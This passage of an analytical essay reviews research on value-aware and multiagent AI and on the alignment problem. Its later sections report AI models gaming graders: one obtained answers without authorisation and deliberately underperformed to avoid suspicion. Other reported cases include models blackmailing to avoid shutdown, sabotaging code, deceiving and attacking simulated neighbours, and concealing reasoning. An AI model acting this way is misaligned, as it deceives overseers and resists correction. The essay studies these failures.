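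A newer model, GPT-5, read the simulation logs and counted behaviours such as deception. Emphasising power increased power-seeking, and its correlation with both betrayal and deception was 0.87. In one run where residents rejected benevolence, a resident identified a weaker neighbour, sent messages to make it less wary, and prepared to attack it. But benevolence correlated with sycophancy, or telling others what they want to hear (0.79).

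Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe these behaviours as emerging autonomously, because they changed only the residents' values. But the prompt for rejecting benevolence tells residents to focus on their own advantage and disregard other people's well-being, which is close to telling them to betray others. The prompt also reverses a value the model already had. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6, it lowered GPT-4o's benevolence from 5.48 to 1.21, while the prompt for holding benevolence raised it only to 5.93. The experiment is good evidence that hostile values can destroy a community under these rules, but it provides little evidence about the effects of small errors in alignment.

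The reported tipping points are also imprecise. The researchers varied the share of residents with a prompt in steps of 25 percentage points and ran each step three times, starting with only 15 residents. A second model, mistral-medium-2505, showed similar overall patterns, and a benevolence test with 100 GPT-4o residents gave similar results. Both models are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026, and the researchers warn that the exact thresholds depend on the model.

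### Professed values and actual advice

In CIVA, the researchers chose the values. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, instead asked whether models act on the values they already profess. They collected 4,941 situations in which someone wants advice, and removed any explicit mention of values. For each situation, a model did three things:

1. It stated whether its advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral about each of Schwartz's ten values.
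2. It replied to the person immediately.
3. In a separate attempt, it wrote out four steps of reasoning before replying.

Two other models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, identified the values in each reply. Their labels agreed substantially with those of human annotators on 240 examples (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement). The alignment rate measures, from 0 to 1, how well the values in the reply match the professed ones. It gives equal weight to the three possible labels, so a model cannot score well by always choosing the most common label. The next table shows the rates on 500 of the situations.

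| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

Random labels would score about 0.3. Reasoning made three models less consistent with their professed values, which Rakshit and colleagues call pseudo-deliberation. GPT-4o often considered stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its reply. Gemini-3-Flash, the newest of the four models, became slightly more consistent. A single exception does not establish a trend, but it is a reason not to assume that reasoning affects newer models the same way.

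The gap also comes partly from how the study measures consistency. Someone who asks whether to leave a secure job may need advice about security and independence, but not about the other eight values. If the model professes to encourage a value but its reply does not mention it, the study counts a mismatch. GPT-4o's average distance from its professed values was 0.1685, on a scale where one omitted value adds 0.05. This is equivalent to omitting three or four endorsed values, which may be sensible in a short reply. Contradicting an endorsed value would be more worrying, but the overall score does not distinguish contradictions from omissions.

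The researchers then built VIVALDI, a system that compares the values in a text with the professed values, plans corrections and rewrites the text. They applied it to GPT-4o's reasoning, its final reply, or both. The table shows the results with up to two rounds of correction. People judged whether each version or the uncorrected reply better matched the professed values. The last column shows how often they chose VIVALDI's version, excluding cases where they had no preference.

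| What VIVALDI corrected | Alignment rate | Preferred by people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (immediate reply) | 0.451 | |
| Nothing (reply after reasoning) | 0.432 | |
| Reasoning only | 0.444 | 60.0% |
| Reasoning, then the reply if needed | 0.521 | 71.4% |
| Final reply only | 0.577 | 65.2% |

Correcting the final reply helped much more than correcting the reasoning. Some of the improvement in the alignment rate is automatic, because VIVALDI keeps a rewritten reply only if the same type of automated judge gives it at least as high a score. The human comparisons are better evidence that the corrections worked, but they don't show which of the last two methods is better, because the last row started from immediate replies and the row above from reasoned ones. The annotators also judged which reply fitted the values, not which gave better advice.

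### Imitating real people

A checker can also learn from what people do instead of relying on a language model's judgement. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents such a checker for agents that imitate particular people, as in a social simulation.

Agents that rely on prompts tend to exaggerate the values they are given. In one study, researchers asked GPT-4o to play a computer worker who rated self-direction at 0.9 and hedonism at 0.6. After a long day of debugging and a heavy dinner, the worker could go to the gym, eat again, sleep or meet friends at a bar. GPT-4o chose the gym 93% of the time, and almost always when hedonism was 0.5 or lower. The researchers consider this unrealistic, although they did not ask people with similar values what they would do.

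Their main test used 1.1 million records from 15,571 users of Yelp, Foursquare and Reddit. Agents had to predict how individual users would rate a business, reply to a post or move around a city. Some agents used GPT-4o-mini with prompts that required increasing amounts of psychological reasoning. The Context-Value-Action (CVA) agent works differently:

1. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on the users' records, suggests several actions.
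2. A separate verifier, trained on real situations, actions and estimated values, scores how well each action fits the person's values in that situation.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

The researchers tested all the agents on users whose data they had kept out of training.

| Agent | Variation in values, compared with real users | Ratings predicted | Places predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
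| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning level 0 | +7% | 36% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning level 2 | −35% | 43% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning level 4 | −41% | 42% | 2% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, no verifier | +28% | 43% | 23% |
| CVA | +1% | 47% | 32% |

More reasoning made the simulated population more extreme and less varied, even though accuracy in predicting individual ratings rose from 36% to 42–43%. Such a distortion would be a serious problem in a policy simulation like the one of Barcelona, where a few stereotyped citizens could replace a diverse population.

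The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model without a verifier is a fairer baseline for measuring the verifier's effect in CVA than GPT-4o-mini, which is a different model and was not trained on users' records. Adding the verifier raised accuracy from 43% to 47% on ratings and from 23% to 32% on places. The evidence on variation is less independent because the same automated tool estimated the values for both training and the test.

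Imitating people accurately is also a different aim from behaving well. An agent that imitates an abusive Reddit user will be abusive, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may reproduce toxic content. To use the architecture for an adviser, someone would have to replace the goal of matching past behaviour with a standard for good advice.

### Norms and institutions for language models

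CIVA's residents had no rule against attacks and no penalty for them. In contrast, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues let language-model agents make and enforce their own norms in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, presented at AAMAS 2026.

The agents share a renewable resource, such as fish in a lake. If the stock after fishing is *R*, it grows before the next round by

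$$rR\left(1-\frac{R}{K}\right)$$

where *K* is the most the lake can hold and *r* is the growth rate. For a lake that holds 100 fish with a growth rate of 0.4, a stock of 50 grows by 10, but a stock of 10 grows by only 3.6. Overfishing therefore leaves less for everyone later. The agents do not receive this formula and have to learn from their catches and from what happens to others.

After fishing, an agent can pay to punish another. Each agent then proposes a norm in ordinary language, the group votes, and everyone sees the winning norm in the next round. The agents themselves decide whether anyone has violated the norm. Choosing a norm this way takes only two requests to the model per agent, one to propose and one to vote, so it is cheaper than a long discussion.

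Gupta and colleagues varied whether resources were plentiful or scarce and whether agents began as altruistic or selfish. They measured how long the resource lasted and how close the harvest came to the best sustainable level. Language models differed systematically in how well they cooperated and formed norms. The researchers had first checked that their framework reproduced known findings about people, such as that cooperation declines without punishment. Because that check used simple rule-based agents, it does not show that language models cooperate for the same reasons as people.

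The 2025 COINE workshop programme included a preliminary study, co-written by Cranefield, of punishment in societies of language-model agents. The 2026 programme included a paper on normative conformity in language models and another on contextual argumentation for assessing values.

Other proposals put the enforcement outside the agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) recommends monitoring agents while they run and using a "governance graph" that specifies norms, roles, rewards and sanctions. A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), tests this on agents that act as competing firms and can collude by dividing up markets. It compares agents without rules, agents with a written ban on collusion in their prompts, and agents under an institution that can penalise them based on public evidence. It makes this comparison because a prompt does not bind an agent as an institution can.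 Montes and Sierra made the same argument for aligning norms when other people build the agents.

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that individually aligned agents can still cause harm together. It therefore recommends testing models inside the institutions that will govern them and making sanctions proportionate and reversible. A badly designed institution could also cause harm, for example if agents learned to get their rivals punished on false evidence.

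### Adding beliefs, desires and intentions

The BDI architecture can add structure inside a single agent. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends letting a language model suggest beliefs and draft plans, while a surrounding program decides which plans to adopt, monitors them and reconsiders them when circumstances change. A language model could, for instance, suggest ten dinners for the care robot's user, including some that no programmer had listed. A conventional program would then compare their effects with the user's targets for health and wealth.

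*Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) argues more broadly for bringing AAMAS concepts to language-model agents. It notes that these agents usually communicate in improvised natural language and do not use formal voting, although the fishing agents now do. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) lists ChatBDI, a system from AAMAS 2025 whose motto is "Think BDI, talk LLM".

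Such combinations have had some testing. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) defines BDI concepts in a formal vocabulary. Its experiments assess how well language models reason and model when given this vocabulary, and also connect the vocabulary to a logic-based agent platform. But these proposals mainly organise beliefs and plans. A BDI agent still needs value priorities like those in Cranefield and colleagues' work to choose a plan by its user's values.

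### Are explicit value models still necessary?

The case against separate value models is that stronger language models may capture people's values better than any formula. Osman and d'Inverno's formula for give and take had its fraction upside down, so it rewarded the members who took the most. A language model working from their plain description would not have needed the fraction. It could also respond to situations that no designer had foreseen. If future models reliably act on such descriptions, a separate value model may add work and new errors without improving decisions.

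Most of the failures described here come from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Newer models may well do better, as Gemini-3-Flash did. But better understanding may not be enough, because GPT-4o recognised many relevant values in its reasoning and still omitted them from its replies, much as Steels's driver knows what a red light means and drives on.

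An explicit model also records whose values the agent should follow. The two uHelp communities want different kinds of fairness, and an agent, however intelligent, can't work out which community's definition applies if nobody has specified it. If the definition is written down, people can correct it and an auditor can check whether the agent used it. Ajmeri and colleagues similarly want any change in an agent's values to have clear, auditable effects on its behaviour.

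Adding a module does not guarantee this transparency. VIVALDI lists its target values explicitly, but language models judge whether a reply satisfies them. CVA's verifier is also a neural network. Its designers can see which words influenced a score, but this is less informative than the argument and ranking that decided Hal's case.

The most practical design would probably keep an explicit record of the user's priorities and any absolute prohibitions in a form people can read, use a language model to interpret them in context, and use a separate program to block forbidden actions. To test whether the explicit record is worth having, researchers could give a current model the same value descriptions with and without it and compare the agent's actions.

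## How does this research relate to the wider AI alignment problem?

The wider alignment problem is how to make capable AI systems pursue what people intend, even when people can't easily check what the systems do. The care robot's user can see the dinner and complain about it, but someone whose language-model agent writes ten thousand lines of code overnight has to rely on tests, another AI system or the agent's own report. Researchers who work on value-aware agents mostly study which values an agent should act on, while those in the wider field worry more about whether a trained system will act on them at all.

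Opinions differ on how well aligned current systems are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, Hubinger (2025) considered most language models of the time "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Vamplew and colleagues, in a passage that McKinlay and colleagues quote, give one reason to expect trouble later. They argue that alignment becomes harder and failures do more damage as agents become more intelligent, gain more possible actions and work in more domains.

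### Choosing the values and making a system follow them

Researchers often divide alignment into the normative problem of deciding which values a system should follow and the technical problem of making it follow them. If a hospital wants a program to allocate scarce beds, for example, deciding whether beds should go to the sickest patients or to those most likely to recover is a normative problem. Making the program apply the chosen rule, rather than a pattern in old records that usually gives the same answer, is a technical one. The methods for combining value systems and selecting norms mainly address the normative problem.

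The technical and normative problems of alignment affect each other. A designer who uses reinforcement learning needs a reward to maximise, which favours moral theories that score outcomes. McKinlay and colleagues link this to the popularity of consequentialism in the literature, and they found that most papers based on moral rules were theoretical. They also repeat the philosopher Margit Sutrop's warning that developers may expect a sufficiently capable AI to settle the normative question for them. A more capable program could better predict how many patients would survive under each rule for allocating hospital beds, but people who agreed on the prediction could still disagree about which patients should come first.

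### How a system ends up with the wrong goal

Reward misspecification is a gap between the objective someone wrote down and what they wanted. The upside-down fraction in the uHelp formula is an unusually clear case. More often, the objective leaves something out. People want a self-driving car to drive safely and smoothly, but that is hard to express as a formula. If a designer rewards short journeys and penalises only collisions, the objective doesn't discourage braking so hard that it injures the passengers.

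Reward hacking happens when an agent exploits such a gap to score well without doing the task. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests might rewrite the tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A weaker model might never have found the answers, so a flawed reward can look harmless until the agent improves.

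Training can also instil a goal that nobody intended even when the reward is correct. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to run to the right, and when the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it. Similarly, a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture. Nobody could have found either problem by checking the reward, because the unintended rule and the intended one gave the same results in the training data.

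Finally, an agent may resist correction. Suppose a robot expects a reward of 10 for finishing a job, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected reward is 8 if it leaves the switch alone and 10 if it can disable the switch without penalty. Any goal that the robot can't achieve while switched off creates this incentive, even if the robot has no fear of death. Nate Soares and colleagues named this problem in 2015, when it was mostly theoretical, but it has since appeared in experiments. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier fictional scenarios in which models from several companies blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. It adds new cases in which frontier models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels.

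### Learning the goal from a person

One influential proposal is to leave the goal out of the program and have the agent learn it. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game for a person and a robot who both receive the same reward:

$$R(s,\ a^{H},\ a^{R};\ \theta)$$

Here *s* is the state, $a^H$ is the person's action and $a^R$ is the robot's. The parameter *θ* represents what the person wants. The person knows *θ*, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value and learns more by watching the person act.

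In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the program assumes that the person acts as if alone. In the cooperative version, the person may do better by teaching. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth *θ* to the person and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If *θ* is 0.52, the person slightly prefers paperclips.

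| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.8 | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

A person working alone would make two paperclips. A robot that saw this would conclude that the person preferred paperclips, without knowing how weak the preference was. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.04 and gains 3.2 from the robot's better choice. By the same calculation, one of each is the best signal whenever *θ* is between about 0.45 and 0.55. The signal works only if the robot understands that the person is teaching.

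The robot's uncertainty also gives it a reason to accept correction, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017. Let *U* be how much a planned action would benefit the person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If the person allows the action only when it would help, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\ \geq\ \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

so waiting is never worse than the other two choices. If *U* is equally likely to be 10 or −6, acting is worth 2 on average, switching off is worth 0 and waiting is worth 5. But if the robot is certain that *U* is 10, waiting has no advantage. If the person also stops good actions by mistake one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9, and the robot does better by ignoring them.

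Many explicit value models have the weakness of treating the values they are given as certain. The care robot assumes its user's targets are correct, so its calculation doesn't allow for the possibility that a programmer entered them wrongly. That hardly matters for a robot that only chooses meals, but it would matter a great deal for an agent that could plan around attempts to correct it. An explicit model can also represent uncertainty, as MORAL does by keeping a probability for each set of weights and asking questions to narrow them down.

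A learned reward also has disadvantages. The parameter *θ* need not contain anything labelled "fairness" or "privacy", so a user may be unable to tell what the robot has learned or to correct one part of it. The basic game has only one person, so it doesn't address disagreements like the one between Frank and Harold. It also needs a correct model of how people choose, and the robot will misinterpret the choices of a driver who is wrong about fuel. McKinlay and colleagues compare an agent whose only value is satisfying its stakeholders with one that has well-defined values for its task. They consider the first flexible but unpredictable, and the second safer because people can predict and audit it.

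They also describe reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, as having evolved from the cooperative game. Both methods learn a reward from people, but the resemblance is loose. In training from human feedback, a company usually collects people's comparisons of answers, fits a reward to them, and trains the model to score highly. Nothing in that procedure makes the finished model uncertain about what people want, so the argument for letting people switch it off doesn't apply to it.

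### What do alignment researchers mean by values?

McKinlay and colleagues' review shows how much the field depends on learned rewards. They found 734 papers from searching work up to November 2023, analysed the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of 172, and read 85 in full. Definitions varied or were missing, and researchers used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. The reviewers describe values as general and abstract, goals as what someone pursues because of their values in a particular situation, and preferences as priorities between options. Someone who values health might adopt the goal of exercising three times a week and prefer swimming to running. An agent that learned only the preference would keep recommending swimming after the person injured a shoulder.

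About a quarter of the 172 papers cited Nick Bostrom, the philosopher best known for warning about superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. A citation doesn't imply agreement, and the reviewers think superintelligence shouldn't be treated as representative of the whole alignment problem. Still, the citations suggest that worries about losing control of AI have strongly shaped the field, including the parts that build modest systems.

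Most of the papers studied alignment between two agents, such as one person and one robot. McKinlay and colleagues were especially critical of how rarely anyone tried to align several utility functions at once. They suspect that alignment researchers overlook existing work on norms because it isn't called value alignment or doesn't use neural networks.

In a second review, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers and similarly found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. When someone chooses one of two answers from a chatbot, the record doesn't show whether that answer was more honest, kinder or simply shorter. Ahmed and colleagues worry that this reduces complex, culturally dependent ideas to binary choices. They also point out that developers are replacing human annotators with synthetic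 data and with language models that judge other models, which could leave people with fewer ways to dispute the values a system learns.

The reviews are limited because a single person did all the coding for McKinlay and colleagues, and Ahmed and colleagues chose influential papers, which may not be typical. There is also a reason to use preferences. People find it hard to define fairness but much easier to say which of two outcomes is fairer, so SVSL-P uses comparisons. However, it uses separate comparisons for each value, which can distinguish a preference for safety from a preference for comfort, while a single overall choice can't.

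Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) argue in *Goal Alignment* that instructions also go wrong because people have mistaken expectations of the agent. They say researchers overlook this and concentrate on how awkward reward functions are to write. Suppose someone asks a robot to bring tea from the garden room and doesn't mention the white rug, because they believe the robot can't cross rugs. The robot can, and it dirties the rug with its muddy wheels. A better language for writing rewards would not have helped, because the instruction was sensible given what the person believed. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose an algorithm that takes the person's incorrect beliefs into account and interacts with them to find their actual goal. Here, the robot would have to realise that the person could object to a dirty rug even though they hadn't mentioned it.

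This differs from learning a value system. The person's values never changed, and the robot might know them well in general, but it didn't understand what the person expected to happen. A value-aware agent could make the same mistake if it treated each instruction as a complete statement of what its user cared about.

### What multiagent research adds and what it takes for granted

Multiagent research is strongest where the two reviews found the rest of the field weak. It has methods for combining many people's priorities, for choosing the norms they live under, and for writing a value down so that people can inspect and dispute it. These methods matter politically as well as technically. McKinlay and colleagues report a concern that if a few developers choose the values of a very powerful system, everyone who doesn't share those values will have to live with the consequences. People can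 at least challenge a choice they can see, such as the setting of *p* in a consensus.

Most of this research assumes that an agent will pursue the values written into it, and for many of the agents in the multiagent literature that assumption is safe. The care robot's program, for example, adds up the shortfalls and picks the meal with the lowest total, and it contains no other goal that could take over. The program may have bugs, and the numbers may be wrong, but its designers can find out exactly how it reached a decision.

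The assumption is much less safe for a large neural network. The guarantees for ethical environments establish which policies earn the most reward in a known, finite environment, but not what a network has learned when it earns that reward or what it will do elsewhere. The agent that ran to the right also earned all the reward available in training. Prompts like those in CIVA can change what a language model does, but this doesn't show that the new behavior will persist when the situation changes. Researchers therefore have to test whether a trained model pursues its intended values.

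### Training values into a model

Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from blackmailing people show both how such training can work and how it can mislead. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an agent reads company emails and learns that an executive called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Like Steels's driver, one of these models broke a rule it knew. It called the situation "an ethical gray area" and recognised that its action could be considered blackmail, but decided that serving its assigned goal came first.

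The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of examples. The table gives the average rate of misaligned behaviour across three dilemmas, which tested for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Size (million tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 | 15% |
| Resisting them with more reasoning about ethics | 30 | 3% |
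| A larger set of the same kind | 85 | about 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

In the first three training sets, the AI faced a temptation much like those in the test. In the last set, a person had the problem and the AI only gave advice, yet this set worked as well at about one twenty-eighth of the size. The AI learned much more from examples that included good reasons than from examples that showed only the right action.

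Much of the improvement depended on an explicit statement of values. Anthropic has published a long document, called a constitution, that describes how it wants Claude to behave. A Claude model drafted each answer in the advice examples, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this rewriting, the rate rose to 19%, barely lower than with no additional training. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not involve blackmail.

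These results support the view that a system can learn values from a description and apply them to new cases. They also show that a test can easily give false reassurance. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. It still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training, although the two models looked equally safe judging by the blackmail rate alone.

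Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models that are now more than a year old, and they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. They also don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its other training encouraged it. This gap is serious because companies train models on many tasks with automatic graders.

### Pleasing the grader

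Højmark and colleagues studied what that kind of training can do. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that wants to help its user and a model that wants to please the grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the models' beliefs:

1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one behaviour and the developer or users prefer the opposite.
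2. It writes a second set of documents in which the two preferences are reversed.
3. The researchers train one copy of the tested model on each set, and give both copies the same tasks.
4. They measure how far the copies' behaviour differs.

The documents have to describe both preferences. In early experiments that described only one, models assumed that the others shared it. A model that began writing code in the grader's favourite style might then have been trying to please its users. The measure compares the odds of a behaviour in the two copies:

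$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here *p* is how often the model shows the behaviour when it believes the grader wants it and the developer doesn't, and *q* is the rate when those beliefs are reversed. Comparing log-odds instead of subtracting the rates prevents rates near 0% or 100% from hiding a strong effect. A positive result means the model follows the grader's preference over the developer's.

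The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please users, developers or the grader. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model served. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. In one task, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its work only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

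| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Calculated from these rates, the measure rises from about 0.75 to 4.2. The documents said that OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty in the first column and finishing the task in the second. The late version therefore tended to side with the grader against its developers in both cases, including the second, where the grader favoured honesty. Its good behaviour there is weak evidence of whether it valued honesty.

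The model's tendency to follow the grader on coding style also generally grew during training, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, became much more sensitive to the grader's preferences after training that taught it to hack rewards. The average shift in its behaviour grew from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't show how the model that OpenAI released would behave. The definition of reward-seeking also covers two motives, and the test doesn't distinguish between them. A model might treat the grader's approval as an end in itself, or seek it to protect some other goal. Either would be a problem for a designer who wants a model to follow a value.

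The finding matters for methods that reward ethical behaviour. Suppose a designer adds a reward for protecting privacy. A model that has learned to protect privacy and a model that has learned to satisfy the privacy grader may both earn the full reward. Increasing the reward won't distinguish them, because it gives both a stronger incentive to protect privacy in training. They behave differently when the grader is absent or makes a mistake, which is when people most need the model to have learned the value itself.

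Reading a model's reasoning might reveal its motive, but this is becoming less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore wants to improve methods for inspecting a model's internal activity, partly to investigate incidents in which Claude and other models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

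The case for value-based explanations is weaker when a language model writes them. If the care robot reports that sustainability was 80 points below its target, the number comes from the calculation that chose the meal. A language model could produce the same sentence after choosing the meal for another reason. Its explanation is evidence about why it chose the meal, but an auditor needs an independent way to check it.

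### Explicit values as a standard for judging models

A defender of explicit value models can accept all this and reply that nobody can identify a failure of alignment without a statement of what alignment requires. Breaking the promise counts as a failure only because the developers wanted honesty. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* provides such a statement and also guides training. Anthropic calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude's character, acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match it, and promises to be open about the differences.

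I find this reply convincing, and it gives multiagent research a role that doesn't depend on building values into the model's decisions. People can disagree about whether an action violates a constitution written in ordinary language. A property such as uHelp's balanced division of labour is much narrower, but a separate program can check it from records of who did which job, without relying on the agent's explanation or another language model's assessment. An operator could use such properties to monitor an agent whose inner workings nobody understands.

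The standard becomes less useful if developers also use it as the training reward. A reward-seeking model would learn to pass the program's check on the division of labour, perhaps by recording one long job as several short ones. Kutasov and colleagues emphasise keeping some tests unlike anything in training, and the same precaution makes sense here. A community could let the agent learn from one measure of fairness and judge it by others, such as interviews with the volunteers.

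Explicit standards can also fail, because a formula can be wrong and some values are hard to measure. For example, an operator who monitors only what a program can count may miss an agent that divides jobs equally but treats everyone with contempt.

### Are multiagent systems the right setting?

Tzeng and Dignum argue that alignment needs better theories of how values depend on one another, and that agents should reason about values over long periods. They also argue that multiagent systems are the right computational framework for that reasoning because people's values differ and often conflict, so an agent that fits one person perfectly may still work badly in a society.

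Tzeng and Dignum give the example of a city planning project in which planners, developers, campaigners and residents disagree about land use, the environment, economic growth and social equality. These groups discuss a first plan, state their needs and negotiate changes, and the planner then revises the plan. Tzeng and Dignum want AI systems to represent these interactions and help resolve the conflicts. A system that learned one reward from everyone's choices would lose information needed for the negotiation, such as which group cares most about a park and what that group would accept in exchange.

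These researchers don't think every system needs values. A robot vacuum cleaner can do its job without them. They also don't expect an agent to act on its user's values at every moment. Someone who cares about the environment might drive to work in a storm and make up for it by skipping a car trip at the weekend. An agent that insisted this person cycle to work anyway would misunderstand how people live by their values.

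This flexibility makes an agent harder to check. If it chooses the car on Monday, an observer can't tell whether it is making a reasonable exception or has stopped caring about the environment. Tzeng and Dignum acknowledge that it is unclear when a temporary deviation becomes permanent and needs correction. An explicit record of each exception and how the agent intends to compensate would help here too, because its user could check at the end of the month whether it had done so.

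Their argument is persuasive about the normative problem, because several people with conflicting values do form a multiagent system, whether or not anyone models them as one. The argument is less helpful for the technical problem, which arises again in every participating agent. Suppose the residents' agent in the planning project is a language model whose training rewarded it for reaching agreements. It might give up the park too easily, even if the other agents negotiated honestly and every step followed the rules. Tzeng and Dignum recognise that systems that learn are especially difficult to verify because their workings are not transparent. The residents would so have to compare the final plan with the priorities they stated at the start, which they could do only if someone had written them down.
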